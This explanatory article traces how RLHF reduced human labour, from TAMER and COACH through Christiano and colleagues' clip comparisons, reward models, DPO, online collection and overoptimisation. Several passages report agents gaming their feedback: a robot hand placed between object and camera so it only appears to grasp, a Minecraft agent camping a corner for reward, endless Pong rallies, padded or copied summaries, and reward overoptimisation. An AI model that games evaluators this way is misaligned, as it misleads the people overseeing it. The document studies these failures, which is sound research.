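# Human labour in RLHF: from scoring every training step to comparing samples, and how far annotator comparisons can scale

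## Why a person cannot score every training step

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training AI systems in which people's judgements of a system's behaviour determine what it learns to do. Developers use it on robots, game-playing programs and, most visibly, the language models behind chatbots. A training run needs millions of scores for the system's behaviour, far more than any person could supply. Developers therefore collect a fairly small number of human judgements and train a second model to predict the rest. It is still an open question whether this saving in human labour will last once systems become more capable than the people judging them.

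Researchers had earlier tried the more obvious approach of having a person watch the learning system and react to what it did. This worked surprisingly well on small tasks but does not scale to large ones, for reasons that explain much of RLHF's design.

### The vocabulary, on one video game

A program learning to play Bowling, an old Atari video game, is an *agent*. At each moment it receives a *state*, here the two most recent images of the screen, and chooses an *action* (move up, move down, bowl, or do nothing). The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions. It is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. After each action, the training algorithm receives a *reward*, a number that measures how good the action was. For a game, the natural reward is points scored. The algorithm then adjusts the policy slightly to bring more reward over time.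 One round of state, action and reward is a *training step*.

In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) ran Bowling at about 20 steps a second. They say standard algorithms need 50 to 100 million steps for such games. Even with that much training, several well-known algorithms scored only 35 to 70 out of a possible 270 on Bowling, probably because the game awards points so rarely.

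Most tasks, unlike bowling, have no built-in score, and writing one is hard. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask what formula would suit a robot helping people around the house. A plausible formula can also reward the wrong thing. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, wanted an agent in the game Minecraft to patrol the edge of a room. If the programmer rewards the agent for reaching each corner and penalises it for cutting across the middle, it will stay in one corner and keep collecting the reward.

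A person watching would see at once that this is not patrolling, and wouldn't need to be good at the task themselves. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare the trainer to a sports coach, who can improve an athlete without being able to match the athlete's performance. One option is therefore to have the person give the reward directly.

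### TAMER: predicting the trainer's score

The best-known early attempt was *TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), by Knox and Stone (2008). The trainer watches the agent and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. Each press assigns a score *h* to the action *a* that the agent took in state *s*. From these scores the agent learns a function, Ĥ(*s*, *a*), that estimates the score the trainer would give to any action in any state. At every step the agent takes the available action with the highest estimated score. When the trainer's score differs from the estimate, the algorithm corrects Ĥ by a fraction of the error. If the trainer presses neither key, the algorithm leaves Ĥ unchanged, since the trainer may have looked away.

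Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to maximise the sum of all future reward, whereas TAMER tries to maximise only the next score. Knox and Stone justify this by arguing that the trainer already considers an action's later consequences when scoring it. Someone who sees a Tetris piece land badly knows it will cause trouble ten pieces later, and punishes it immediately. The agent then only has to predict the trainer's score, which is much easier than working out which of the last thousand actions lost the game. However, the agent's foresight can be no better than the trainer's.

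In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) had nine people train Tetris agents. The instructions on the paper's supplemental site (2009) told trainers to expect about ten minutes of practice and fifteen of training, and to judge each piece's placement while the next one fell. By their third game, the agents cleared 65.89 lines on average, while comparable programs learning without a trainer had cleared five lines or none. After thousands of games, however, the best of those programs cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, far more than the human-trained agents.

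Tetris suited the method because the agent placed fewer than one piece a second, slowly enough for a trainer to judge each placement. In Knox and Stone's other task, Mountain Car, a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The agent took a new action roughly every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to label each one. Knox and Stone therefore assumed that a key press referred to something that happened between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier and spread the credit over the steps in that window, so the trainer was scoring short stretches of behaviour rather than single steps. The agents learned faster at first than programs without a trainer, but one of those programs, well tuned, caught up after about five attempts.

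Deep TAMER, the version that Warnell and colleagues tried on Bowling, replaced the simple formula behind Ĥ with a deep neural network that could work from raw screen images. Such networks normally need a great deal of data, so the researchers limited how much of it had to come from people. They trained the image-processing layers beforehand on random play, without human feedback, and stored every key press so that the algorithm could learn from it repeatedly. Nine trainers each spent 15 minutes and gave about one signal for every 25 steps, or on the order of 1,000 signals per session. The average agent outscored its trainers after seven minutes, and six of the nine trainers finished with an agent that bowled better than they did.

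That last result is the most encouraging one in this early work, because it means people can teach an agent to do a task better than they can do it themselves. Trainers do not need to be specialists either. Li, Hung and Whiteson studied 209 adults and 352 children at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, and found that agents could learn a version of the video game Mario from both groups. Still, bowling is easy to judge because anyone can see how many pins fell.

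### COACH: feedback as a comparison with the agent's habits

TAMER assumes that the same action in the same situation deserves the same score, regardless of how the agent behaved earlier. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to teach a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without walking through certain squares. Participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 (scolding and a mild electric shock) to +50 (praise and treats).

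The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour in advance. For two rounds it behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the participant's group. In the third round every participant saw the same passable route. On average, only the group that had watched the dog behave badly gave positive feedback on the first step of that route. Their average was +9.8, compared with −18.3 for people who had watched it behave passably and −10.8 for those who had watched it behave well.

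MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that people judge an action against what they have come to expect. Reinforcement learning already had a quantity of this kind, the *advantage*:

A(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*)

Here Q(*s*, *a*) is the expected total future reward after taking action *a* in state *s* and then following the current policy, and V(*s*) is the expected total when following the current policy from state *s*. Suppose a good action is worth 10 and a poor one 2. If the agent picks between them at random, V is 6, so the good action has an advantage of +4 and the poor one −4. Once the agent picks the good action nine times in ten, V rises to 9.2, the good action's advantage shrinks to +0.8, and the poor action's falls to −7.2. When the agent always picks the good action, its advantage is zero. Praise that tracks the advantage therefore fades as good behaviour becomes normal.

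The COACH algorithm (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) treats the trainer's signal as an estimate of the advantage and uses it to update the policy directly. A positive signal makes the agent's recent actions more likely, a negative signal makes them less likely, and no signal leaves the policy unchanged. Its developers tested it on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which made a decision every 33 milliseconds. The trainer used a game controller to teach the robot five behaviours, such as following a ball or shuttling between a ball and a cylinder. Each behaviour took less than two minutes to teach.

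On the same robot, TAMER learned three of the five behaviours and tended to forget earlier lessons. In one test, the trainer had taught the robot to stay still near the ball with a burst of rapid rewards. When the trainer later gave a single reward for staying still, the robot drove off, because TAMER treated that reward as a lower score than the earlier burst, so moving forward now scored higher. How an algorithm interprets a human signal can matter as much as the signal itself. However, the robot study is weak evidence that COACH is better, since the only trainer was one of COACH's inventors.

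The same reservation applies to Deep COACH, the neural-network version by Arumugam and colleagues. Two of the researchers trained Minecraft agents to walk to a gold block and to patrol a room, in 10 to 15 minutes with fewer than 100 feedback signals. They had slowed the game to give themselves time to react. They also say that a trainer cannot give feedback on every step, because the trainer has to watch for a while before forming a view.

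### Trainers fall silent as the agent improves

In the Minecraft experiments, feedback dropped steadily over training and had almost stopped by the end of the patrol task. Most of Knox and Stone's Tetris trainers quit by the end of the fifth game of ten, saying they did not think they could make the agent play any better. The advantage reading predicts this decline, but fatigue could also explain it, as MacGlashan and colleagues concede. Their dog experiment is better evidence because all three groups had trained for the same number of rounds, so fatigue cannot easily explain why the groups judged the same step differently.

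In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012) tried to reverse the decline in feedback by building a Tetris agent that chose worse moves whenever its trainer gave feedback less often. Among people who had trained their agents successfully, this seemed to draw more feedback, though the groups were small and the difference fell short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Across all participants, however, these agents learned to play worse than agents that always chose the best move they could.

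Results in that experiment also varied widely between trainers, though all of them had the same two keys and the same kind of learning algorithm. Near the end of training, 47 of the 79 agents could clear more than 100 lines a game, and 23 could clear no more than one.

A person makes an awkward reward function because, unlike a formula, they don't give the same behaviour the same score at step ten and at step ten million. Their standards rise, their attention drifts, and they stop giving feedback just when the remaining errors have become rare and hard to spot.

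### The arithmetic

Suppose a person did try to score everything. Warnell and colleagues put the simulated experience that one 2017 method needs at about 10 million steps, well below the 50 to 100 million of standard algorithms. At one second of attention per step:

10,000,000 seconds ÷ 3,600 ≈ 2,800 hours

A full-time working year is about 2,000 hours, so scoring a single training run would occupy one person for well over a year. A run of 100 million steps would take nearly 14 years. Engineers also usually train a system more than once.

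One second per step is an assumption, and a trainer could go faster by watching at game speed and reacting only occasionally, as in Deep TAMER. At 20 steps a second, 10 million steps last about 139 hours, or three and a half working weeks. That is far less time than at one second per step, but the trainer would have to press a key about 400,000 times without losing concentration, and 24 of every 25 steps would still get no signal of their own. A simulator that could run much faster than real time would also have to run at the person's pace.

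Deep TAMER needed only 18,000 steps (15 minutes at 20 steps a second), not 10 million. That was enough because the trainer's feedback already accounted for the later consequences of each action, the task had four actions, and success was visible within seconds. The Tetris results suggest that tasks without these advantages need longer training. The strongest Tetris play came from long practice, which requires a score that is available even when no trainer is present.

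### What RLHF changes

TAMER already contained a model that predicted human scores, which the agent used to choose its next action while the trainer watched. In RLHF as most developers practise it, the model scores outputs in the trainer's place. The system being trained produces a sample of outputs, such as clips of a robot moving or answers to a question, and people called annotators pick the better one from each pair. A *reward model* learns from those choices to score any output, and the training algorithm then uses its scores to improve the policy for as many steps as it needs. Kaufmann and colleagues consider it a defining feature that the person need not be present continuously and the agent never has to wait. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues report in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) that, in the 2017 version by Christiano and colleagues, human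 feedback could cover as little as 1% of the agent's actions.

Training a reward model on a small sample of human judgements saves labour, but the model can repeat an annotator's mistake across millions of steps, whereas a trainer who scores every action spoils only one step with a careless score. RLHF therefore depends on whether people can supply enough comparisons to keep the reward model accurate as the policy changes, and whether their judgements are good enough to copy, especially when outputs become harder to assess.

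## Training a reward model on comparisons

Researchers often cite *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), as the start of modern RLHF. The team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, trained simulated robots and Atari players using only people's choices between pairs of short video clips. Kaufmann and colleagues date the idea of learning from such choices to two groups working independently in 2011. The earlier systems had handled small problems, whereas Christiano and colleagues wanted to train agents that need thousands of hours of practice.

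One test was to teach a backflip to Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. People can easily see which of two attempts came closer to a backflip, even though few could steer the robot through one.

### Three processes running side by side

The system has two neural networks, the policy and the reward model, and three processes keep them up to date.

In one process, the policy acts in the game or simulation and learns from the reward model's score for each step. The researchers removed other clues about the goal by blacking out the score display in the Atari games and no longer signalling to the agent that it had lost a life.

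Meanwhile, the software cuts pairs of one- to two-second clips from the policy's behaviour. It favours pairs for which several versions of the reward model make different predictions. An annotator watches both clips and answers "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell". The third process refits the reward model to the answers so far and sends the new version back for use in training the policy.

The three processes run asynchronously. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that separating the reward model from the policy also lets developers test the reward model on its own and train the policy on behaviour that nobody has judged.

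Most of the annotators were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. The researchers told them to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge only what they saw in it. Those working on Atari first played the game for five minutes. The researchers also defined good behaviour for each task. For Ant, a four-legged robot, the most important criterion was standing upright, and if the clips were equal on that, annotators were to choose the faster robot. The experiments therefore tested whether comparisons can convey a goal the researchers already knew, so they could check the results against the task's true reward.

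### Turning choices into scores

A choice shows which clip is better but not by how much. To get numbers out of choices, Christiano and colleagues used the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each clip has a hidden score, and that the wider the gap between two scores, the more likely people are to pick the higher one:

P(A over B) = exp(R_A) / [exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B))]

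Here R_A is the sum of the reward model's scores for all the steps in clip A, and R_B is the same sum for clip B. If the two sums are equal, the formula predicts that people will choose A half the time. If R_A is higher by 1.1, the prediction rises to 75%. A gap of 2.2 gives 90%, and a gap of 4.6 gives 99%. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict each player's chance of winning.

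Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the annotators' answers as well as possible. The *loss* measures how badly they fit. For one comparison it is:

loss = −[μ_A × ln P(A over B) + μ_B × ln P(B over A)]

If the annotator chose A, μ_A is 1 and μ_B is 0. If the annotator chose B, these values are swapped. For a tie, both are one half. The software discards pairs marked "can't tell".

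Suppose the reward model gives clip A a total reward 1.1 higher than clip B, so it predicts a 75% chance that the annotator picks A. If the annotator picks A, the loss is −ln 0.75, or 0.29. If the annotator picks B, the loss is −ln 0.25, or 1.39. In both cases, training adjusts the reward model to favour the clip the annotator picked. The gradient with respect to the score difference is three times as large in the second case, because the prediction was off by 75 percentage points instead of 25.

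Over many comparisons, this procedure gives the size of the gap between clips as well as their order. If people prefer clips like A to clips like B three times out of four, the average loss is lowest when the gap is 1.1. The size of the gap comes from how often people disagree, so if everyone always chose A, the data wouldn't show whether A was slightly better or far better, and the fit would keep widening the gap. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proved in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that this way of modelling choices can fail to recover the right reward function when the choices contain no randomness, even with unlimited data.

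Adding 100 to both totals also changes no prediction, so comparisons fix the scores only up to a constant, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the reward model's scores to an average of zero and a fixed spread before using them to train the policy.

They also made an allowance for slips. Annotators sometimes press the wrong key, however obvious the answer. Under the plain formula, a gap of 10 means that a person would choose the worse clip about once in 22,000 times, so a single slip produces a loss of 10 and can distort the scores. The researchers assumed instead that annotators answer at random 10% of the time. A prediction of 75% then becomes:

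0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 50% = 72.5%

No prediction can now exceed 95%, and the worst possible loss on one comparison is about 3.

A network trained on a few hundred answers can easily memorise them instead of learning what they have in common. To guard against this, the researchers usually trained three reward models on different random samples of the answers and averaged their scores. For each model, they held back more than a third of the data to check its predictions on comparisons it had not seen.

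### Where the formula fits people badly

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the probability of an annotator preferring one sample to another depends only on the gap between their scores. It also assumes that someone who prefers A to B and B to C will usually prefer A to C. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), real preferences violate both assumptions.

Training still produces scores when no set of scores can match people's preferences exactly. Pukdee and colleagues show that these scores are the closest fit the formula allows, with the most weight on the pairs that come up most often. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by three to one. If all three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives A, B and C the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Someone looking only at the scores would conclude that people had no preference.

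Christiano and colleagues added their own assumption that people judge a clip by the sum of the rewards in it. Knox and colleagues give a counterexample with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is still heading straight for the wall when the clip ends. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum because nothing bad has happened yet, but Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would choose the second.

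They propose that people judge by *regret*, the amount of future reward that the agent lost by acting less well than it could have. When actions have predictable results, this is:

regret = V\*(start) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V\*(end)]

V\* is the total reward an agent could expect from a given moment onward if it acted as well as possible. The first car has high regret because its V\* falls sharply during the clip. Knox and colleagues collected human choices in a simple grid-based game and found that regret predicted those choices better than summed reward did. The reward functions learned using regret also led to policies that better matched what people wanted.

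However, the regret model assumes that annotators can recognise the best available action, which becomes less plausible the less they know about the task. Summed reward is also simpler to work with and remains the most common choice, according to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). The 2017 study may have reduced the problem by telling Atari annotators to consider only the events in the clip and ignore how the agent had got into its situation, which is close to asking them to add up rewards.

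### Why comparisons instead of scores, and clips instead of frames

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. This was their experience with annotators, not the result of a controlled test. They did test whether a reward model learns better from comparisons or scores, using a program that knew the true reward and could give both without error. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks. The researchers think this is because rewards there vary greatly in size, which makes exact totals hard to predict. On Atari, where they had reduced rewards to little more than a plus or minus sign, neither method was consistently better.

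Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) also reach a mixed conclusion in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, a theoretical analysis of scores that contain a distortion common to every answer to the same question, as when a grader is generous with all answers on a favourite subject. Subtracting one answer's score from another's removes the distortion. But differences can be harder to learn from than the scores themselves, so plain scores may do better when the distortion is small. Comparisons have this advantage only when the two outputs share a starting point. The clips in the 2017 study generally began in different situations, so the advantage cannot explain much of the robot result.

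*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) gives more direct evidence on consistency, though its judges were AI models. Two models judged descriptions of a simulated spacecraft's landing attempts, and both were more accurate when comparing descriptions than when scoring them. The stronger judge's scores bunched at the extremes, with 274 descriptions receiving 0 and 731 receiving 9. As a result, half of the pairs formed from those scores were ties, compared with only 2.7% of its direct comparisons. How far this applies to people is uncertain, but human graders may well lose information in the same way if they use only a few points on a scale.

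Christiano and colleagues had annotators compare clips rather than single frames to save the annotators' time. People need a moment to work out what they are looking at, and the researchers found in early experiments that cutting clips below one or two seconds hardly sped up the answers. Above that length, viewing time grew roughly in proportion to clip length, so they tried to use the shortest clips for which this held. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per comparison, though less per frame. On the robot tasks, getting the same results from single frames would have taken many more comparisons.

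Annotators also judge each clip as a whole, so they don't have to decide which moment deserved the credit. The reward model has to learn which steps people liked from many overlapping examples. TAMER, by contrast, had to estimate which of the last few actions a key press referred to.

### What the agents learned, and how much human time it took

Annotators took three to five seconds per comparison on average.

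| Task | Human comparisons | Human time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | roughly 35 to 60 minutes per task | close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | about 5 hours per game | from complete failure to better than training on the game score |
| Hopper backflip | 900 | under an hour | repeated backflips, landing upright |
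| Half-Cheetah robot running on one leg | 800 | under an hour | success |
| Driving level with other cars in Enduro | about 1,300 | between one and two hours | success for much of the game |

The researchers compared these agents with two others. One trained on the true reward, and the other trained on comparisons from a program that always chose the clip with more true reward. Depending on the robot task, human comparisons ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful. On most Atari games, agents trained on human comparisons did about as well as those trained on the program's or slightly worse, and often did only about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer of the program's comparisons. Possible reasons include human mistakes, disagreement between contractors, and bursts of labelling that covered some parts of the game too heavily.

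The clearest failure was Qbert, a game in which a character hops around a pyramid changing the colour of its blocks. With human comparisons the agent never learned to beat the first level, but with the program's comparisons it eventually came close to the results of ordinary training. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of Qbert confused the annotators. In Breakout and Space Invaders, even error-free comparisons never brought the agent up to the level of training on the game score. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's announcement of the work, lists Breakout and Qbert as games where the method "failed to work at all".

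OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead satisfied its evaluators by placing its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. More comparisons from the same camera angle would not have helped, because the evaluators were accurately reporting what they saw.

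In a few cases, human feedback did better than the true reward or the program's error-free comparisons. Enduro is a racing game that awards points for passing cars, and an agent that starts out driving at random hardly ever passes one. Annotators tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, so the agent could learn long before it scored. It outperformed the same type of algorithm trained on the game's points, but only roughly matched a different algorithm that also used the points. On Ant, human comparisons beat the program's, apparently because the instruction to prefer an upright robot encouraged a useful intermediate step. The task's built-in reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but it was less effective.

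The backflip task had no built-in reward function for comparison, so the OpenAI researchers spent two hours writing one. They thought the flip it produced was much less elegant than the one learned from under an hour of human comparisons.

These results are promising but rest on few runs. Each result with human feedback on the robot tasks and Atari games comes from a single training run, while the other results are averages over three or five runs. The researchers supplied the comparisons for two of the eight robot tasks and for all three new behaviours, and they knew the system far better than a contractor would.

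### What the saving counts

Christiano and colleagues say that people gave feedback on "less than 1%" of the agent's interactions with its environment. This counts the steps that appeared in a clip somebody judged. On Atari, each clip had 25 steps and each run had 50 million, so:

5,500 comparisons × 2 clips × 25 steps = 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the run

The abstract on the conference's website and DeepMind's announcement both give a lower figure, about 0.1%. The Atari and backflip numbers do not support it. The backflip used 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips, which make 45 minutes of footage, about 1% of the 70 hours the robot practised in simulation.

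The researchers also say they reduced the "interaction complexity" by roughly three orders of magnitude, or a factor of about a thousand. This factor compares how much the agent interacts with its environment to how much human feedback it needs, so it depends on how the feedback is counted. People gave one answer for about every 9,000 Atari steps, which is nearly four orders of magnitude. Counting the steps people saw gives a factor of about 180, or a little over two orders of magnitude, so three is a fair round number between the two results.

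Scoring all 50 million steps at one second each would take a person about seven working years, whereas the annotators spent about five hours comparing samples.

That made human labour about as cheap as computing. The researchers estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing, for a day on a rented machine, and that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36, for five hours at the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would bring diminishing returns. But in DeepMind's announcement, three of them wrote that the number would have to come down before the method could work on real-world problems. Both views are reasonable, because the $36 depends on a task that an untrained person can judge in a few seconds. It also leaves out the time spent writing instructions and managing the contractors.

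### The reward model has to generalise

This reduction in labour depends on the reward model correctly scoring behaviour that no one has judged. In the Atari runs, it scored more than 99 steps for every one that an annotator saw. The unseen steps also differ systematically from the seen ones, because the policy keeps changing towards whatever the reward model scores highly. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, one Pong agent learned to keep a rally going forever instead of winning points.

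Language models pose the same problem on a larger scale, because even one question has a practically unlimited number of possible answers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. Annotators made 64,832 comparisons, each time reading a post and choosing the better of two summaries. The reward model was a language model that could already write summaries, with an added final layer that outputs a single number. The loss was the same as before, except that each summary got a single score instead of a sum over steps.

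Scoring complete answers to the same prompt also avoids the dispute over regret. Knox and colleagues show that regret and summed reward predict the same choices when two pieces of behaviour start from the same point, run to the end and involve no chance events.

Stiennon and colleagues tested the larger of their two main reward models on summaries of news articles, a kind of text absent from its training data. It agreed with annotators 66.5% of the time, almost as often as annotators agreed with one another (66.9%). It was also sensitive to small changes in meaning. When the researchers swapped people's roles in summaries of posts, it scored the original summary higher 97.2% of the time.

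However, the reward model was biased towards longer summaries. When annotators improved a summary by making it shorter, the reward model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. Training a policy on such scores can push it to write longer summaries than people want.

The trained policies still wrote clearly better summaries. People preferred summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries. But annotators spent thousands of hours on the comparisons. Even 2,000 hours would average nearly two minutes per comparison, whereas people took three to five seconds to compare a pair of clips.

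### Direct preference optimisation

Developers can also skip the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, usually called DPO, that trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

DPO starts from a precaution that was already common in RLHF. Because a reward model is reliable only for outputs similar to those it has learned from, developers penalise the policy for moving too far from a *reference model*, usually the language model as it was before this training. A number β sets the strength of the penalty. For any reward function *r*, there is an exact formula for the policy π that best balances reward against the penalty. Solved for the reward of an answer *y* to a prompt *x*, it reads:

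r(x, y) = β ln[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β ln Z(x)

The first term measures how much more likely the policy is to give this answer than the reference model is. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which makes it very expensive to estimate. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels out. If annotators preferred answer *w* to answer *l*, the loss becomes:

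loss = −ln σ(β ln[π(w | x) / π_ref(w | x)] − β ln[π(l | x) / π_ref(l | x)])

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), the same curve that turned a gap of 1.1 into 75%. Suppose β is 1, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the other. The difference in brackets is then ln 4, so the policy implicitly predicts that people will choose the preferred answer 80% of the time. Training raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, with the largest adjustments where the policy's implied ranking is most wrong.

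DPO uses one fewer network and doesn't need to generate new answers during training. On the Reddit task, the language model GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for standard RLHF. People comparing the two methods' summaries directly preferred DPO's 58% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues tested models with at most 6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so these margins may not hold for larger models.

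DPO does not by itself reduce the number of human judgements needed. For summaries, Rafailov and colleagues reused the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had paid for. For dialogue, they used a public dataset of 170,000 conversations, each ending in two answers and a record of which one a person preferred. A developer without a suitable dataset still has to hire annotators.

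## Collecting comparisons at the start or throughout training

Introductions to RLHF usually describe a single round of human work. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, lists three steps: train a language model on example answers, collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them, then train the policy against that reward model. In this *offline* version, the annotators finish before reinforcement learning begins. In *online* collection, they keep comparing the policy's latest outputs while it trains. Many developers do something in between, collecting a new batch of comparisons every week or so.

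Experiments since 2017 suggest that one batch of comparisons collected at the start can be enough for simple tasks and light training. With harder tasks or longer training, the reward model goes out of date, and annotators need to compare new samples.

### How a reward model goes out of date

Suppose annotators compare summaries written by a language model that has not been trained to summarise. The longer summaries tend to leave out less, so annotators mostly prefer them, and the reward model learns to score longer summaries higher. Training then lengthens the policy's summaries until they are longer than any the annotators saw, and the extra words are padding. The reward model was not trained on comparisons that show where length stops helping, so its scores keep rising and the policy keeps adding words.

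This is *distribution shift*, where the reward model has to score outputs unlike the ones it learned from. As *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) points out, the initial model's outputs are mostly poor, so the early data contain few of the good outputs the reward model must score later, and its high scores are the least trustworthy.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested the offline version by gathering every comparison at the start of training. The program that always picked the clip with more true reward supplied the answers, so human error played no part. The agents still did poorly. In Pong, they learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to the endless rallies. The researchers concluded that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. Early clips probably showed a beginner repeatedly missing the ball, so the reward model could learn a lot about losing points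 but very little about winning them.

The standard method also collected much of the labelling early, but continued it throughout training. When training had run twice as long, annotators were making about half as many comparisons per unit of time. This gave the reward model a reasonable start and still provided some comparisons of new behaviour.

### Online collection on a language model

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, compared offline and online collection on GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 774 million parameters. In two style tasks, the model continued a passage from a book, either in a happy tone or with vivid physical description. In the other two tasks, it summarised Reddit posts or news articles. Annotators picked the best of four outputs instead of two, which made better use of the time they spent reading the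 prompt.

For online collection, the researchers had to stop the policy from running ahead of the annotators. They set a minimum number of human judgements for each point in training:

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) × [1 − (1 − n/T)²]

Here n is the number of outputs the policy has produced so far in training, T is the planned total (2 million), N₀ is the number of judgements required before training starts, and N is the number required by the end. If N₀ is 10,000 and N is 60,000, the annotators must have supplied 31,875 judgements a quarter of the way through training and 47,500 halfway through. When they fell behind the required number, the software paused training until they caught up. It also kept at least 1,000 requests waiting so that the annotators never ran out of work. The researchers trained the reward model once at the start and 19 more times during training, each time on all the judgements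 collected so far.

On the style tasks, collecting comparisons throughout training made little or no difference. When each policy was trained with 5,000 judgements, people preferred the offline and online policies equally often for happy continuations, and preferred the online policy 52% of the time for descriptive ones. Collecting 20,000 judgements instead of 5,000 hardly helped either. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that style needs little data because a language model can already recognise a cheerful sentence.

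When the online and offline policies were each trained on 60,000 judgements, people preferred the online policy's summaries for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit, which does not match its detailed results.) These figures come from single training runs, and results varied a lot between runs. On Reddit posts, the online policy trained on 60,000 judgements beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time, though it should have been at least as good. An advantage for online collection is plausible, but this experiment doesn't firmly establish it.

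Fresh comparisons also did not stop the online policy from learning mostly to copy. It took 71% of its sentences directly from the source on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Annotators still preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news. They liked summaries made by simply copying the source's first three sentences even more than the policy's.

One advantage of copying is that copied sentences are usually true. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, and the copying policy was accurate on 26 Reddit posts and 29 news articles, compared with 6 of each for the original language model. They had told annotators to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying. They suspected that some annotators were checking for copied text as a quick way to confirm accuracy, and so rewarding something other than a good summary. Online collection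 keeps the reward model close to the annotators' choices, including those the developers would not have wanted.

Collecting comparisons throughout training also made poor labels harder to catch. Annotators had to answer quickly, and by the time the contractor identified a poor worker, some of that person's answers had already gone into the reward model. The software was also complicated, and a bug in any part could break the whole run. One code change reversed the sign of the reward. Annotators had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggested giving annotators a way to stop a run that has gone wrong.

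Ziegler and colleagues concluded that collecting comparisons in batches was the right compromise between collecting them all at the start and collecting them continuously. Researchers collect a batch, train the reward model, train the policy with the reward model fixed, and then collect another batch from the new policy. Each batch can take days, which leaves time to check the answers before using them.

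### Overoptimisation

If a policy trains too long between batches of comparisons, *overoptimisation* sets in, meaning that the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. Finding the point where this starts would take very many human comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true quality. This model judged 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from 90,000 of these judgements. The researchers then trained policies against the smaller models while tracking the large model's score.

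They measured how far a policy had moved by its *KL divergence* from the initial model. For each answer the policy writes, this takes the natural logarithm of how many times likelier the answer is under the policy than under the initial model, and then averages over answers. It is zero if nothing has changed, and 4.6 if the policy's answers are typically about 100 times likelier than before. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward after reinforcement learning followed this curve:

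R(d) = d × (α − β ln d)

R is the improvement over the initial model. The numbers α and β depend on the reward model. A higher α means quality rises faster at first, and a higher β means the reward model becomes misleading sooner.

If α = 1 and β = 0.4, values chosen only for illustration, the true reward at d = 2 is 2 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.69), or about 1.45. It peaks at 1.79 when d is about 4.5. By d = 10 it has fallen to 0.79, and beyond about d = 12.2 the policy is worse than before training. The peak is always at d = e^(α/β − 1), so it occurs at a larger d when β is smaller. If β were 0.3, the true reward at d = 10 would be 3.09, almost exactly its peak.

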